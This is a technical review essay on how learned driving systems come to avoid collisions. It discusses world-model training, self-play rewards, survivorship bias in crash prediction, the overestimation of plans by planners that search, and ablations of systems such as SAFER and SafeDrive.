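comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software, uses a world model as a training ground. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a network that generates the video a car would record if it moved in a given way. Most of their experiments use a version trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings. A driving policy practises inside this generated video, and Goff and colleagues wrote no driving rules for it.

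The policy still learns from people. At each step, a "plan model" supplies the action that the policy should have taken. According to comma.ai's companion blog post, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the plan model learned from the paths of human drivers. Unlike the policy, it also receives images from a few seconds later in the original recording, which it uses to plan a way back to where the human driver ended up. The policy therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, which is hard to learn from copying recordings alone. In a simulator test of returning to a sensible position in the lane, the policy passed all 24 scenarios, while a policy trained only on recordings passed 5.

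This kind of training suits lane keeping better than learning about danger. It does not penalise collisions, and it does not show the policy convincing ones, because the world model is also given the later images and generates video to match them. In one of Goff and colleagues' examples, a traffic light turns green because the recorded future requires it. If the policy drives towards a hazard, the video may likewise still reach the safe ending, and the policy would not see what its mistake could have caused.

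The road tests cannot show whether the policy learned to avoid collisions without being programmed to. About 500 users drove some 40,000 trips with the policy, which steered for 52% of the distance. A conventional cruise control with radar handled speed and slowed the car for traffic. Goff and colleagues measured how much people used the system, but not collisions. Any collision avoidance came from paths driven by humans, the radar system and the supervising driver.

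### Self-play with a price on collisions

The most impressive safety figures come from an agent with no world model and no search. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it in GIGAFLOW, a simulator they built at Apple and describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. One policy controls every moving road user on a map, up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and learns from all of them at once. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training and used no human driving data.

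The researchers call the reward "minimalistic", but it covers safety thoroughly. The agent loses points for

- hitting vehicles or pedestrians, with an extra penalty at high speed
- leaving the road
- crossing a stop line at a red light
- reversing
- accelerating, braking or turning too harshly
- each time step, except while it stands still.

Each agent gains points for reaching waypoints, moving forward, and staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. The size of most of these rewards and penalties varies at random between agents, so some drive cautiously and others take risks. Each agent receives its own settings as an input. A small share of the cars also brake for no reason or temporarily fail to see other vehicles, so the rest must learn to cope with bad drivers.

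In a long simulated test, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco. The comparison favours the policy because every other road user in the test ran the same policy with settings that put safety first, and the simulator directly supplied the positions and speeds of nearby traffic.

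Benchmarks with other kinds of traffic are more informative. In 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions. Its developers reviewed them all and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way. The review was not independent, but even all 187 collisions amount to only 0.4% of scenes.

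GIGAFLOW's reward encourages agents to avoid collisions but doesn't specify how. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but most could not merge. After 100 billion, they all got through.

Later self-play agents also have safety signals. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) subtracts 0.75 points for a collision and awards 1 for reaching the goal. Episodes continue after a crash, so an agent can incur the penalty several times. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for the others, so it loses future reward much as it would if the episode ended. *Argus* (2026), which extends self-play to camera images, ends the drive and subtracts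 half a point for a collision, even when another car hits the ego vehicle from behind.

A penalty does not guarantee safe driving on unfamiliar roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained on 10 maps without human data caused a collision in 42.8% of test scenes with rule-based traffic. With 50,000 maps, the rate was 3.8%. Human examples helped most when there were few maps. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

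### Road rules that nobody rewarded

Self-play can also test whether penalising collisions leads agents to follow traffic rules that have no reward of their own. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained GIGAFLOW-style policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They penalised collisions and red-light violations but gave no reward or penalty at stop and give-way lines. GIGAFLOW is less clear evidence because its paper gives conflicting accounts of the reward at stop lines.

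When Sisask and colleagues tested the policies in CARLA, stop-sign violations were common. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policies had learned to give way when a collision threatened, but not to follow the rule of stopping at an empty junction. Since the sample contains only violations, it doesn't show how often the policies give way correctly.

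The red-light rule had its own penalty. In the simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined, the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. (Most of the others came from a difference between how CARLA and the training simulator define a violation.) The penalty had taught the policy to avoid the line rather than wait for the light. This kind of workaround is harder when the policy has to give way, because the other car is actually in the road.

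Rules that emerge this way suit the agents that trained together. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. A car that stops only when it predicts a collision may work well among copies of itself but confuse a pedestrian who expects it to stop at a stop sign.

Sisask and colleagues' set-up also allows a more direct test. Each agent's collision penalty has a random weight between 0 and 1, and a collision ends its drive only if the weight is at least 0.5. An agent with a weight near zero therefore has almost no programmed reason to avoid other cars, except any delay a crash causes. The benchmark results use the maximum weight. Running the same policy at zero would show how much avoidance remains without the penalty, although the network would still have learned from agents that were penalized. Training a separate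 policy with the weight fixed at zero would remove that influence.

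## What the world model must have seen to foresee a collision

A collision penalty, however large, affects planning only when the world model predicts a collision. World models tend to miss collisions because logs of competent driving contain almost no crashes. Dangerous moments in these logs nearly always end safely because the driver braked or swerved in time. A model trained on such logs learns that danger tends to pass and has few examples of what happens when a driver keeps going. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias. Martin and colleagues' idealised agent, which grows more confident with every risk it survives, has the same problem.

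### How often the crash goes missing

The Wisconsin researchers used 100 dashcam recordings in which the recording car is in a collision. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each model received one video frame and the path the car actually took, but nothing about how other road users would move. It then generated a 25-frame video of what would follow. Viewers who did not know which model had produced each video noted whether it showed a collision.

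Half a second before impact, Vista and GEM, two published models trained mainly on ordinary driving, generated the collision in 9 and 12 of the 100 scenes, respectively. The researchers' own "neutral world model", which was also trained on crashes, generated it in 86.

In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, Vista and GEM avoided the crash because either the car left its given path, for instance by slowing down, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other scenes, the other road user changed course or vanished. In one recording of a van crossing the road, Vista made the van fade away and GEM stopped the car.

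Unrequested braking in the world model's predictions is particularly bad for a planner. When the planner evaluates a plan to keep going, the model predicts what would happen if the car braked, so the planner scores the plan as if it were as safe as braking.

A single frame doesn't show how fast another vehicle is moving, so some of the predictions of no collision made two seconds ahead may have been reasonable guesses. That explanation is much weaker for predictions made half a second ahead. A model that predicted crashes everywhere would also have done well on this test, so the researchers ran all three models on 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection. The neutral model generated a false collision in 8% of them, and Vista and GEM in 2%. On 100 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving, no model generated false collisions in more than 1%.

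These checks leave out near misses, because the uneventful clips come from early in the recordings, before anything goes wrong. The neutral model's training clips have a similar gap, because nearly every dangerous scene in a collection of accident videos ends in an accident. This reverse survivorship bias could teach a model that danger always ends in an accident.

### How the neutral model learned about crashes

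The neutral model started as Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose network that generates video by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained it on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from the dashcam collection; 6,194 of the dashcam clips showed a crash. They repeated the clips with turns five times because most of the others showed the car going straight or barely moving. After that, 41% of the training samples contained a crash. Dashcams don't record a car's motion, so the researchers estimated each car's path from the video.

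The network first learned to reproduce driving videos. The researchers then froze it and trained an added branch that makes the video follow a given path. This branch can also take boxes that mark where other road users will be, but the planner leaves them out, so the model has to predict how those road users will move.

An ordinary training error counts every part of the picture equally, so buildings and sky outweigh a pedestrian who fills a few pixels. In the second stage, the researchers therefore multiplied the squared error at each location of the compressed video by

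W = 1 + q A.

Here A is large inside the boxes around road users, and q is 1 if the boxes are available for that frame and 0 otherwise. The background still counts, but mistakes about other road users count more. This weighting made generated road users, especially pedestrians, follow prescribed paths more closely. The researchers did not repeat the crash test with the weighting or the crash clips removed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 86%.

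### Whether better predictions lead to better choices

To choose between candidate paths, the system generates a four-second video for each one. An object detector finds the road users in the video, and a hand-written formula scores the result:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12.

S is 1 if the system detects nothing within half a metre of the car. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 0.5, and is lower the sooner something is detected that close. T is similar but uses a one-metre margin, and C rewards smooth driving. P normally rewards progress, but if the model predicts that carrying on as before would be dangerous, P rewards slowing down instead. By the degrees introduced earlier, P is a scripted response, because the researchers decided what the car should do about the danger the world model predicts.

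They first tried this on 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one path was good. Choosing at random would score between 0.48 and 0.58, and always picking the better path would score 0.959. Choosing with Vista's videos scored 0.637, and with the neutral model's, 0.783. Judging by these scores, the neutral model led to the right choice in about four scenes out of five, and Vista in about three. NAVSIM also fails paths that leave the drivable area, which the formula ignores, so part of the remaining gap may not come from the world model.

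The second test used a real van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. In six trials, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path, in three of them from behind a parked vehicle. A person drove the van toward the dummy's path at roughly 2 to 4 m/s. The researchers picked ten camera frames from each trial, five from before the crossing and five from when the driver was slowing for the dummy. For each frame, the system had to choose between carrying on and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

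Before the dummy began crossing, the system chose correctly in all 30 frames with Vista and in 27 with the neutral model, where all three errors were braking slightly too early. Once the dummy was crossing, the system chose correctly in all 30 frames with the neutral model but in only nine with Vista. In one frame from a crossing, carrying on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 with the neutral model, while with Vista's videos carrying on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59.

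The neutral model was not trained on footage from this van, so its predictions carry over to an unfamiliar camera and street. But the 60 frames come from six slow approaches at one site, and the model never controlled the van. The model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, and a van moving at 3 m/s would travel about 70 metres in that time.

### Where else the crashes can come from

Real crash videos are scarce, and they show only what one driver did in each situation. A simulator can supply many more crashes. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a video model on about 4 million clips of real driving and 88,000 from the CARLA simulator. A competent rule-based driver controls the car in some of the CARLA clips, while in others the steering and speed are random, which produces the dangerous driving that the real logs lack.

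The simulated clips made the model better at following a requested path, which was one of Vista's main failings in the crash test. On real scenes from a dataset not used in training, its average deviation from that path fell from 1.18 to 0.86. Real video scores 0.58 because estimating motion from video is imprecise, so the clips removed about half of the avoidable error.

The effect on decisions was smaller. In 300 NAVSIM scenes where one of two policies failed, choosing between the policies with ReSim scored 69.7 out of 100 when it was trained without the simulated clips and 74.1 when it was trained with them. The gain may understate the value of dangerous examples, because in both versions the network that judged the videos had learned from safe and dangerous CARLA drives. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often ReSim predicts a real crash.

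Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, had the agent itself look for danger. Their system, RaWMPC, predicts ten steps ahead from camera images and estimates the probability of each kind of violation. A plan's score rises with progress and falls with these probabilities, which are weighted 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for disobeying a traffic sign and 30 for a collision.

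During training in CARLA, the agent samples 50 action sequences and ranks them by predicted cost. It then executes one of the five with the lowest cost, one of the five with the highest, or a random one. At first every choice is random, because an untrained model can't predict which actions are dangerous. By the end of training, no choices are random, and 30% of the executed sequences come from the highest-cost group.

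| Actions tried during training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, cheap and expensive | 88.3 | 70.5% |
| Random and cheap | 83.9 | 61.7% |
| Random only | 70.4 | 46.8% |

The first two rows differ only in the deliberately bad actions, so they are the closest thing here to a controlled test of whether a planner benefits when its model has been trained on dangerous driving. Because the driving score also covers other violations, it doesn't show how many collisions this training prevented.

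Sun and colleagues also kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share that came from logs of safe driving. The score was 87.3 with none, 88.3 with 10% and 87.0 with 30%. They suggest that safe logs displace useful examples of failure, which is plausible, but differences of about a point are weak evidence for it.

The resulting model tends to overpredict collisions. It predicted 99% of collisions with pedestrians, but only 52% of its warnings about them were correct. For collisions with vehicles, the figures were 84% and 62%.

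### Letting worse drivers make the mistakes

Qu and colleagues built SAFER's training data from the failures of other driving agents. They trained a new copy of Roach and saved it at 13 points between 200,000 and 4 million training steps, which gave them agents that drove badly to different degrees. They also added random noise to some of the driving and had the expert make scripted mistakes, such as braking late or failing to move off when the road was clear.

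| Driver | Steps | Collisions | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10.00 million | 1,669 | 10 minutes |
| Partly trained drivers, with noise | 10.05 million | 28,629 | 35 seconds |
| Expert, with noise and scripted mistakes | 2.00 million | 268 | 12 minutes |
| All | 22.06 million | 30,566 | 72 seconds |

The weaker drivers caused 94% of the collisions. The scripted mistakes caused few, because late braking was allowed only where the expert could still stop in time. These mistakes mainly add near misses and recoveries, which the dashcam collection lacks.

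The data also include different actions in similar situations. When the expert would have braked for a hazard, cars that braked were roughly half as likely to crash within 1.6 seconds as cars that didn't. Logs of competent driving contain few cases where the driver fails to brake for a hazard, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn this difference.

Even with thousands of crashes in the data, how they are sampled for training matters. A crash ends the episode, so in ordinary training excerpts, crashes would appear only at the far end of the horizon of SAFER's collision predictor. Qu and colleagues added excerpts that start at each step before the end of an episode, so the predictor also learns about crashes a tenth of a second away.

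The expert's labels may matter less than the failures. A DreamerV3 agent trained on an extended version of the corpus without these labels drove about as well overall, although its encoder came from the expert.

Only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions that Qu and colleagues classified in the first version of the corpus involved pedestrians. They added 6.5 million steps, some with pedestrians scripted to step into the car's path. After retraining, pedestrian collisions fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometres. Collisions with vehicles fell too, so the benefit probably did not come from the scripted pedestrians alone. The predictor still missed most of the finished planner's crashes, so training on many staged failures does not guarantee that the model will predict the planner's own.

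*World Engine* (2026) offers evidence on a larger scale, although its driving policy does not search a world model while driving. The researchers found scenes in driving logs where a trained policy would have crashed or left the road, generated variants in which other vehicles behaved differently, and trained the policy further on these variants. Increasing the ordinary training data from 12,000 to 103,000 scenes kept improving performance in common situations, but the gains levelled off in rare, dangerous ones. In those rare situations, the further training improved performance more than doubling the ordinary data did.

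This training also rewards the policy for avoiding collisions, so the improvement isn't due to the data alone. But further training on rare scenes from the logs improved performance in dangerous situations more than further training on common scenes, so the choice of scenes matters too. On a Huawei production system that had already learned from 80,000 hours of driving, the full method reduced simulated collisions by up to 45.5%.

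### Choosing the crashes is part of the design

Showing a model crashes specifies consequences, not responses. A model that has learned what follows from driving into a van's path still leaves the planner to choose between braking, waiting and swerving. In practice, most of these systems also contain some guidance about the response:

| System | Source of dangerous examples | Guidance about the response |
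|---|---|---|
| Neutral world model | Real crash videos | The score favours slowing down when the model predicts danger |
| ReSim | Random driving in a simulator | The candidate paths come from existing driving policies |
| RaWMPC | Plans that the agent itself rates as bad | None beyond the weights on violations |
| SAFER | Weaker drivers and scripted mistakes | The expert's action at every state, and the desired-speed rule |

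RaWMPC comes closest to working out its responses from consequences alone, though its designers still penalised collisions heavily. When Sun and colleagues trained the part that proposes actions on an expert's choices instead of the system's own, the driving score fell slightly, from 88.3 to 86.8, so the agent did not need demonstrations to find good manoeuvres.

The mix of training data can have the same effect as a penalty. If the world model in the van example was trained on so many crashes that it doubles every collision probability, the agent brakes at a true risk of about 14% instead of 29%, just as it would with an accurate model and a 100-point penalty. An engineer could therefore delete the penalty from the reward and reproduce its effect through the data, and nobody reading the reward function would notice. For the same reason, a model trained on 41% crashes is not quite "neutral".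 A mix that matched real roads would contain almost no crashes, and the model would again fail to predict them.

This makes unprogrammed avoidance hard to demonstrate. The fewer examples of a hazard the designers include, the stronger the case that the agent worked out for itself how to avoid it, but the less likely the model is to predict the collision. Testing a model that had seen cars hit other cars, but never seen them hit cyclists, could show whether knowledge of one kind of crash extends to another. None of these studies deliberately withheld a type of collision to test this.

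## How the planner's search helps or harms safety

A planner can choose a plan that ends in a crash even if its world model predicts most crashes. It acts on the plan with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it. Comparing more plans gives the planner more chances to find a good one, but also to find one that the model overestimates.

### Why the winning plan tends to look too good

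Suppose SAFER's planner scores 270 equally good candidates, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. On average, the candidate it picks would look about 2.8 points better than it is. With 2,700 candidates, the average error would be about 3.5 points.

This can do harm only when some candidates are better than others. In the van example, at a collision risk of 40%, driving on is worth about 64 points and braking about 74. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of five points and the planner compares one way of driving on with one way of braking, it wrongly drives on about 8% of the time. If it compares 100 equally risky ways of driving on with one way of braking, it wrongly drives on about two-thirds of the time.

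Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let J(a) be the model's score for a plan a, and J\*(a) the score the plan would get if the model predicted its consequences correctly. The model's error is e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a). The planner chooses â, and the best plan under J\* is a\*. The proof assumes that the list of candidates is fixed in advance and that the error on each candidate averages to zero over the randomness of training.

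The planner chooses the highest score, so J(â) ≥ J(a\*). Taking averages gives E[J(â)] ≥ J\*(a\*), because the error on a\* averages zero. Subtracting E[J\*(â)] from both sides gives

E[e(â)] ≥ J\*(a\*) − E[J\*(â)] ≥ 0.

The middle expression is the average regret, the score that the planner loses by not choosing the best plan. It cannot be negative, because no candidate is better than a\*. The planner therefore overestimates the score of the plan it chooses by at least this amount on average.

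A second result holds for any model, even one whose errors do not average zero:

J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*).

This bound on the regret follows from replacing each J\* with J − e and using J(a\*) ≤ J(â) again. It depends only on the model's errors on the chosen plan and the best plan. The planner can make a serious mistake because the model fails to predict a crash in the chosen plan, or because it scores a better plan, such as waiting at the junction, too low.

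SAFER does not quite meet the assumptions of the first result, because its second round of candidates depends on the first round's scores, and the car follows an average of the 16 best candidates rather than the single best one. The proofs also assume that the designers' objective is correct. If the objective gives pedestrians too little weight, a planner with perfect predictions can still hit them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends distinguishing a missing safety objective from an underestimated hazard, so that nobody blames the world model for a fault in the objective.

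### When more search helps

Errors on similar plans are rarely independent. If the model overestimates every candidate by ten points, the planner still chooses the same plan. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured this shared error on simulated control tasks by executing 128 candidates from each starting situation. A constant shared by all the candidates accounted for between 35% and 83% of the variance in the scoring error. Neighbouring driving plans probably share much of their error too, so the example with 270 independent errors exaggerates the effect.

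The remaining errors still limited the search. When Lu and colleagues scored the candidates by their true outcomes, adding more kept improving the choice, but the improvement levelled off when they used predicted outcomes. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, a planner using one model succeeded 89.6% of the time, and 89.3% with three times as many candidates. Scoring the original number of candidates with three separately trained models, and penalising disagreement between them, raised success to 92.0%. SAFER averages five value estimates but doesn't penalise disagreement between them. The estimates also share most of their network, so their errors probably overlap.

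Search can also fail by missing a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from scoring errors in robot tasks by giving the model a plan known to work. If the model scores this plan above everything the planner tried, the search missed a good option. Otherwise, the model overrates a bad one. In development tests on the block-pushing task, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the model never scored the known solution above the planner's candidates. There, a score based on real outcomes ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time, but the same score based on predicted outcomes did so only 54% of the time. Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only in the tasks where search had been the problem.

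In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only how the planner generated its candidates, keeping the models, the scoring and the number of candidates fixed. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, so at least 55% of the original failures were due to the search. The tasks were also robot and navigation tasks. Jia and colleagues' test would suit SAFER because the expert's response to a hazard could serve as the known solution, but Qu and colleagues did not run it.

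Planners have some protection against overrated plans. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates close to an existing robot policy's action, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model's errors. Averaging the best candidates may also help. In 24 of Yin and colleagues' block-pushing tasks, a planner that executed its single best-scored candidate made 35% of its moves outside the range of the training data, and its plans ended with about four times the predicted cost. A planner that averaged its best candidates left that range in 0.7% of moves, and its predicted and actual costs nearly matched. The two planners also used different search algorithms, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

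Planners can also be too optimistic for reasons other than their search method. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that, in a simulated navigation task with a 10-step horizon, every planner overestimated its returns by about 2 points, whichever way it searched. The likely cause was a value estimate deliberately trained towards the high end of the possible returns.

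### What each part of SAFER contributed

Qu and colleagues tested each version of SAFER on 76 routes in CARLA, with three random seeds per route, for 228 drives. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. Unlike in training, a drive continues after a collision.

They started with the prior, the network that imitates the expert, and added one part at a time. Collisions and red lights run are per 100 km:

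| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run | Drives ending blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 1.3 | 14.9% |
| Search without the risk term | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 5.7 | 7.0% |
| Search with the risk term | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.3 | 4.8% |
| Online adaptation of the dynamics only | 0.72 | 14.7 | 22.7 | 1.0 | 8.3% |
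| Full online adaptation | 0.77 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 1.3 | 6.6% |
| Targeted pedestrian data as well | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 11.0% |

Search without the risk term did not significantly change the driving score. The car got stuck less often and completed more of each route, but it ran more than four times as many red lights. It also ignored 8.0 stop signs per 100 km, compared with 0.5 for the imitation policy. The small increases in collisions were within the variation between seeds.

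This version is a poor test of unprogrammed avoidance because it keeps the penalties, Roach's value estimates and the desired-speed rule, which also covers red lights and stop signs. Even with these signals, the car did not collide less often when it searched for the highest return than when it copied the expert.

Comparing individual decisions with the recorded driver's can overstate the benefit of the search. In 200 situations that had led to recorded crashes, the planner braked harder than the driver 98.5% of the time. The average predicted collision probability was 1.3% for the planner's plans and 16.6% for the recorded actions. But the imitation policy's average was 1.6%, so the search added little. These estimates also come from the model used to choose the plans, so the search may have biased them downwards.

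The risk term made the clearest difference. It cut pedestrian collisions by 38% and raised the driving score by 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.13. The versions with and without it use the same trained networks and differ only in whether the planner's score subtracts predicted collision risk. With the risk term, the car also got stuck slightly less often and completed slightly more of each route, so the improvement did not come from stopping more.

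The risk term's large effect is surprising, because a correctly predicted crash should already lower a plan's score more through lost future return than through the risk term. The risk term may matter so much because Qu and colleagues gave collision examples 20 times the normal weight when they trained the risk predictor, but not when they trained the network that predicts whether the episode continues. That network may therefore miss more crashes, which would reduce the predicted loss of return. Giving collisions the same extra weight when training that network would test this.

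### Correcting the model where the planner goes wrong

During online adaptation, SAFER drives for a million steps, about 28 hours, and keeps training on the results. After every 256 steps, it makes 32 updates, using equal amounts of the original data and its own recent driving. When the search chooses an overrated plan, the car starts to carry it out, and the model can learn from what happens. The encoder stays fixed, as do the imitation policy and the value estimates, which would need new expert labels to update.

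When Qu and colleagues updated only the dynamics network, red-light violations fell from 4.3 to 1.0 per 100 km, and stop-sign violations from 4.6 to 1.3. The objective and the networks that score the imagined states stayed the same, so much of this rule-breaking must have come from poor predictions of the results of the planner's own actions. Pedestrian collisions fell, to 8.8 per 100 km, only when the reward and risk predictors were also updated. The planner can therefore choose unsafe actions because the model predicts the wrong future or because it gives a wrong estimate of how dangerous a future is.

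The correction raised the driving score by 0.07 on routes in the four towns where the car had practised, but did not change it in the two towns without training data. On ten held-out routes in one of the practice towns, the score rose by 0.16, though ten routes are too few to be conclusive. The practice also includes crashes caused by the planner, which limits this method to simulators or closed test tracks.

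Retraining with the targeted pedestrian data reduced collisions further, but the car got stuck more often. The driving score rose by 0.03, which was not significant. The final system still hit something about every 4.5 km. The search can exploit errors in the risk predictor just as it exploits errors in the estimated return, which may be why the predictor missed most of the final system's crashes.

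### A world-model agent without a risk term

Qu and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on SAFER's extended data. Neither agent has a separate risk term. TD-MPC2 searches while driving, as SAFER does, but DreamerV3 does not.

| Agent | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Drives ending blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% |
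| DreamerV3 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 17.1 | 11.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.43 | 5.6 | 27.2 | 52.6% |

DreamerV3 matched SAFER's driving score and hit about four pedestrians over all its drives, compared with SAFER's 20. So an agent can learn to avoid pedestrians on these routes without a risk term or a search, although DreamerV3 still learned from the desired-speed rule and the collision penalty, and its encoder came from Roach. TD-MPC2's poor result shows that search does not guarantee good driving, but Qu and colleagues did not investigate whether TD-MPC2 did poorly because its planner was exploiting errors in its world model.

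The ablation removed the risk term only from an earlier version of the system, before online adaptation and the extra pedestrian data were added. Testing the final system without the risk term would show whether better training makes the term unnecessary, and would also allow a fairer comparison with DreamerV3.

The results were different in MetaDrive, where DreamerV3 crashed in 19.4% of the test scenes in ordinary traffic and SAFER in 18.6%. In the safety-critical version, which adds a vehicle on a path chosen to collide with the ego vehicle, DreamerV3 crashed in 44.3% and SAFER in 31.4%. SAFER had practised online for a million steps, including against such vehicles, while DreamerV3 learned only from the recorded data. The gap therefore doesn't show how much the search or the risk term helped.

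The reward may also have contributed. In the MetaDrive training data, a collision with a vehicle does not end the episode. A step with contact scores −1, while an ordinary step at 10 m/s scores about 1 for progress. A brief contact therefore reduces the total reward about as much as a delay of a fifth of a second. In CARLA, a collision ends the episode and adds a penalty, so DreamerV3 had a much stronger incentive to avoid one. Retraining DreamerV3 in MetaDrive with episodes that end at a collision would separate the effect of the reward from that of the lack of online practice.

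SAFER's scores fit this explanation. Qu and colleagues broke down the planner's advantage over the imitation policy in four dangerous scenes from each simulator. In CARLA, the risk term accounted for 6% to 54% of the advantage. In MetaDrive, where the reward has no desired-speed rule, it accounted for 27% in one scene and 74% to 88% in the other three. They chose these scenes as illustrations, so the shares may not be typical.

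Even in MetaDrive, CurricuVLM had the lowest crash rate without a risk term. It trains a policy on generated dangerous scenes and does not search a world model. It crashed in 25.1% of the safety-critical tests and completed 73.4% of the road, almost as much as SAFER's 74.5%.

### Adding safety through training or through scoring

*WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a collision penalty to the training of a policy that plans from camera images. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers, while a world model that predicts the next latent state helped to train its encoder. In a second stage, the policy proposed groups of slightly different paths. Each point on a path scored −1 where the path hit another road user and 0 elsewhere. Training then shifted the policy towards paths that scored above their group's average. The system does not search through imagined futures while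 driving, so the penalty affects its choices only through training.

On nuScenes, this second stage reduced the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, while the average distance from the human driver's path barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48 metres. On NAVSIM, the no-collision score rose only from 97.5 to 97.8, and the time-to-collision score stayed at 94.0, perhaps because the penalty covers contact but not near misses. The paper's headline 83% reduction in collisions on nuScenes is relative to an earlier system and also includes the effect of a better encoder and planner.

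*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) judges the safety of candidate paths when choosing between them. It starts with 256 typical paths and uses a coarse safety check to keep 128. For each of these, a world model predicts how nearby road users would move if the car took that path. The system then estimates the probability of avoiding each road user at each of eight moments over the next four seconds. It multiplies these probabilities, so one likely collision is enough to give a path a poor safety score.

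Kim and colleagues tested the world model with and without this kind of scoring on NAVSIM:

| World model | Safety scoring after prediction | No-collision score | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Bird's-eye grid | None | 98.8 | 95.5 |
| Bird's-eye grid | One set of scores for the whole scene | 99.2 | 96.5 |
| Separate road users | One set of scores for the whole scene | 99.2 | 96.7 |
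| Separate road users | Whole scene, plus each road user and moment | 99.5 | 97.2 |

Adding a world model did not reduce collisions by itself. The scores improved only when the system also used the model's predictions to judge safety. SAFER's ablation shows the same pattern, but the differences here are small. On a test with 12,146 scenes, 0.2 points correspond to about 24 collisions. All the versions also include the coarse safety check, so even the first row has some safety scoring.

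A simple rule did almost as well as Kim and colleagues' learned scores. When they discarded any path that overlapped with another road user's predicted motion, the no-collision score was 99.3, compared with 99.5 when they scored each road user separately. Both methods depend on the same predictions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the learned scores are not formal safety guarantees.

In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA where the car's actions affect what happens next, SafeDrive completed only 42.4% of routes without an infraction. WoTE, an earlier planner that also scores paths with a world model, completed 31.4%.

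In one of SafeDrive's failures, a car has stopped beside the ego vehicle's path with its door slightly open. SafeDrive chooses a path that clears the car, then hits a pedestrian who gets out. More candidate paths or stricter scoring would not have helped unless the model had predicted that someone might get out. The open door was a visible clue, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether the system's latent state represented it.

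## What the latent states of world models contain

SafeDrive's collision at the open car door has several possible explanations. The latent state may have left out the door. It may have included the door, but the world model failed to predict that someone would get out. Or the model may have predicted the pedestrian, but the scoring gave the prediction too little weight. Each fault needs a different repair, but any of them could produce the same collision.

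We can distinguish between encoding, predicting and using a hazard. A network encodes a hazard if its latent state for the current moment contains enough information to identify the hazard. It predicts the hazard if its imagined states include the hazard before it appears in the scene. It uses the hazard if changing that information changes the chosen action. Probes can test encoding and prediction, but testing use requires an intervention.

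### How a probe works

To build a probe for a quantity such as the distance to the car ahead, a researcher freezes the network under study and runs it on recorded scenes. For each frame, the researcher saves the latent state and the true value of the quantity, which a simulator can supply. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a careful researcher puts all the frames from a drive in the same set. Otherwise, the probe can score well by using features that identify the street instead of features that encode the distance.

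A linear probe has the form

ŷ = w · z + b,

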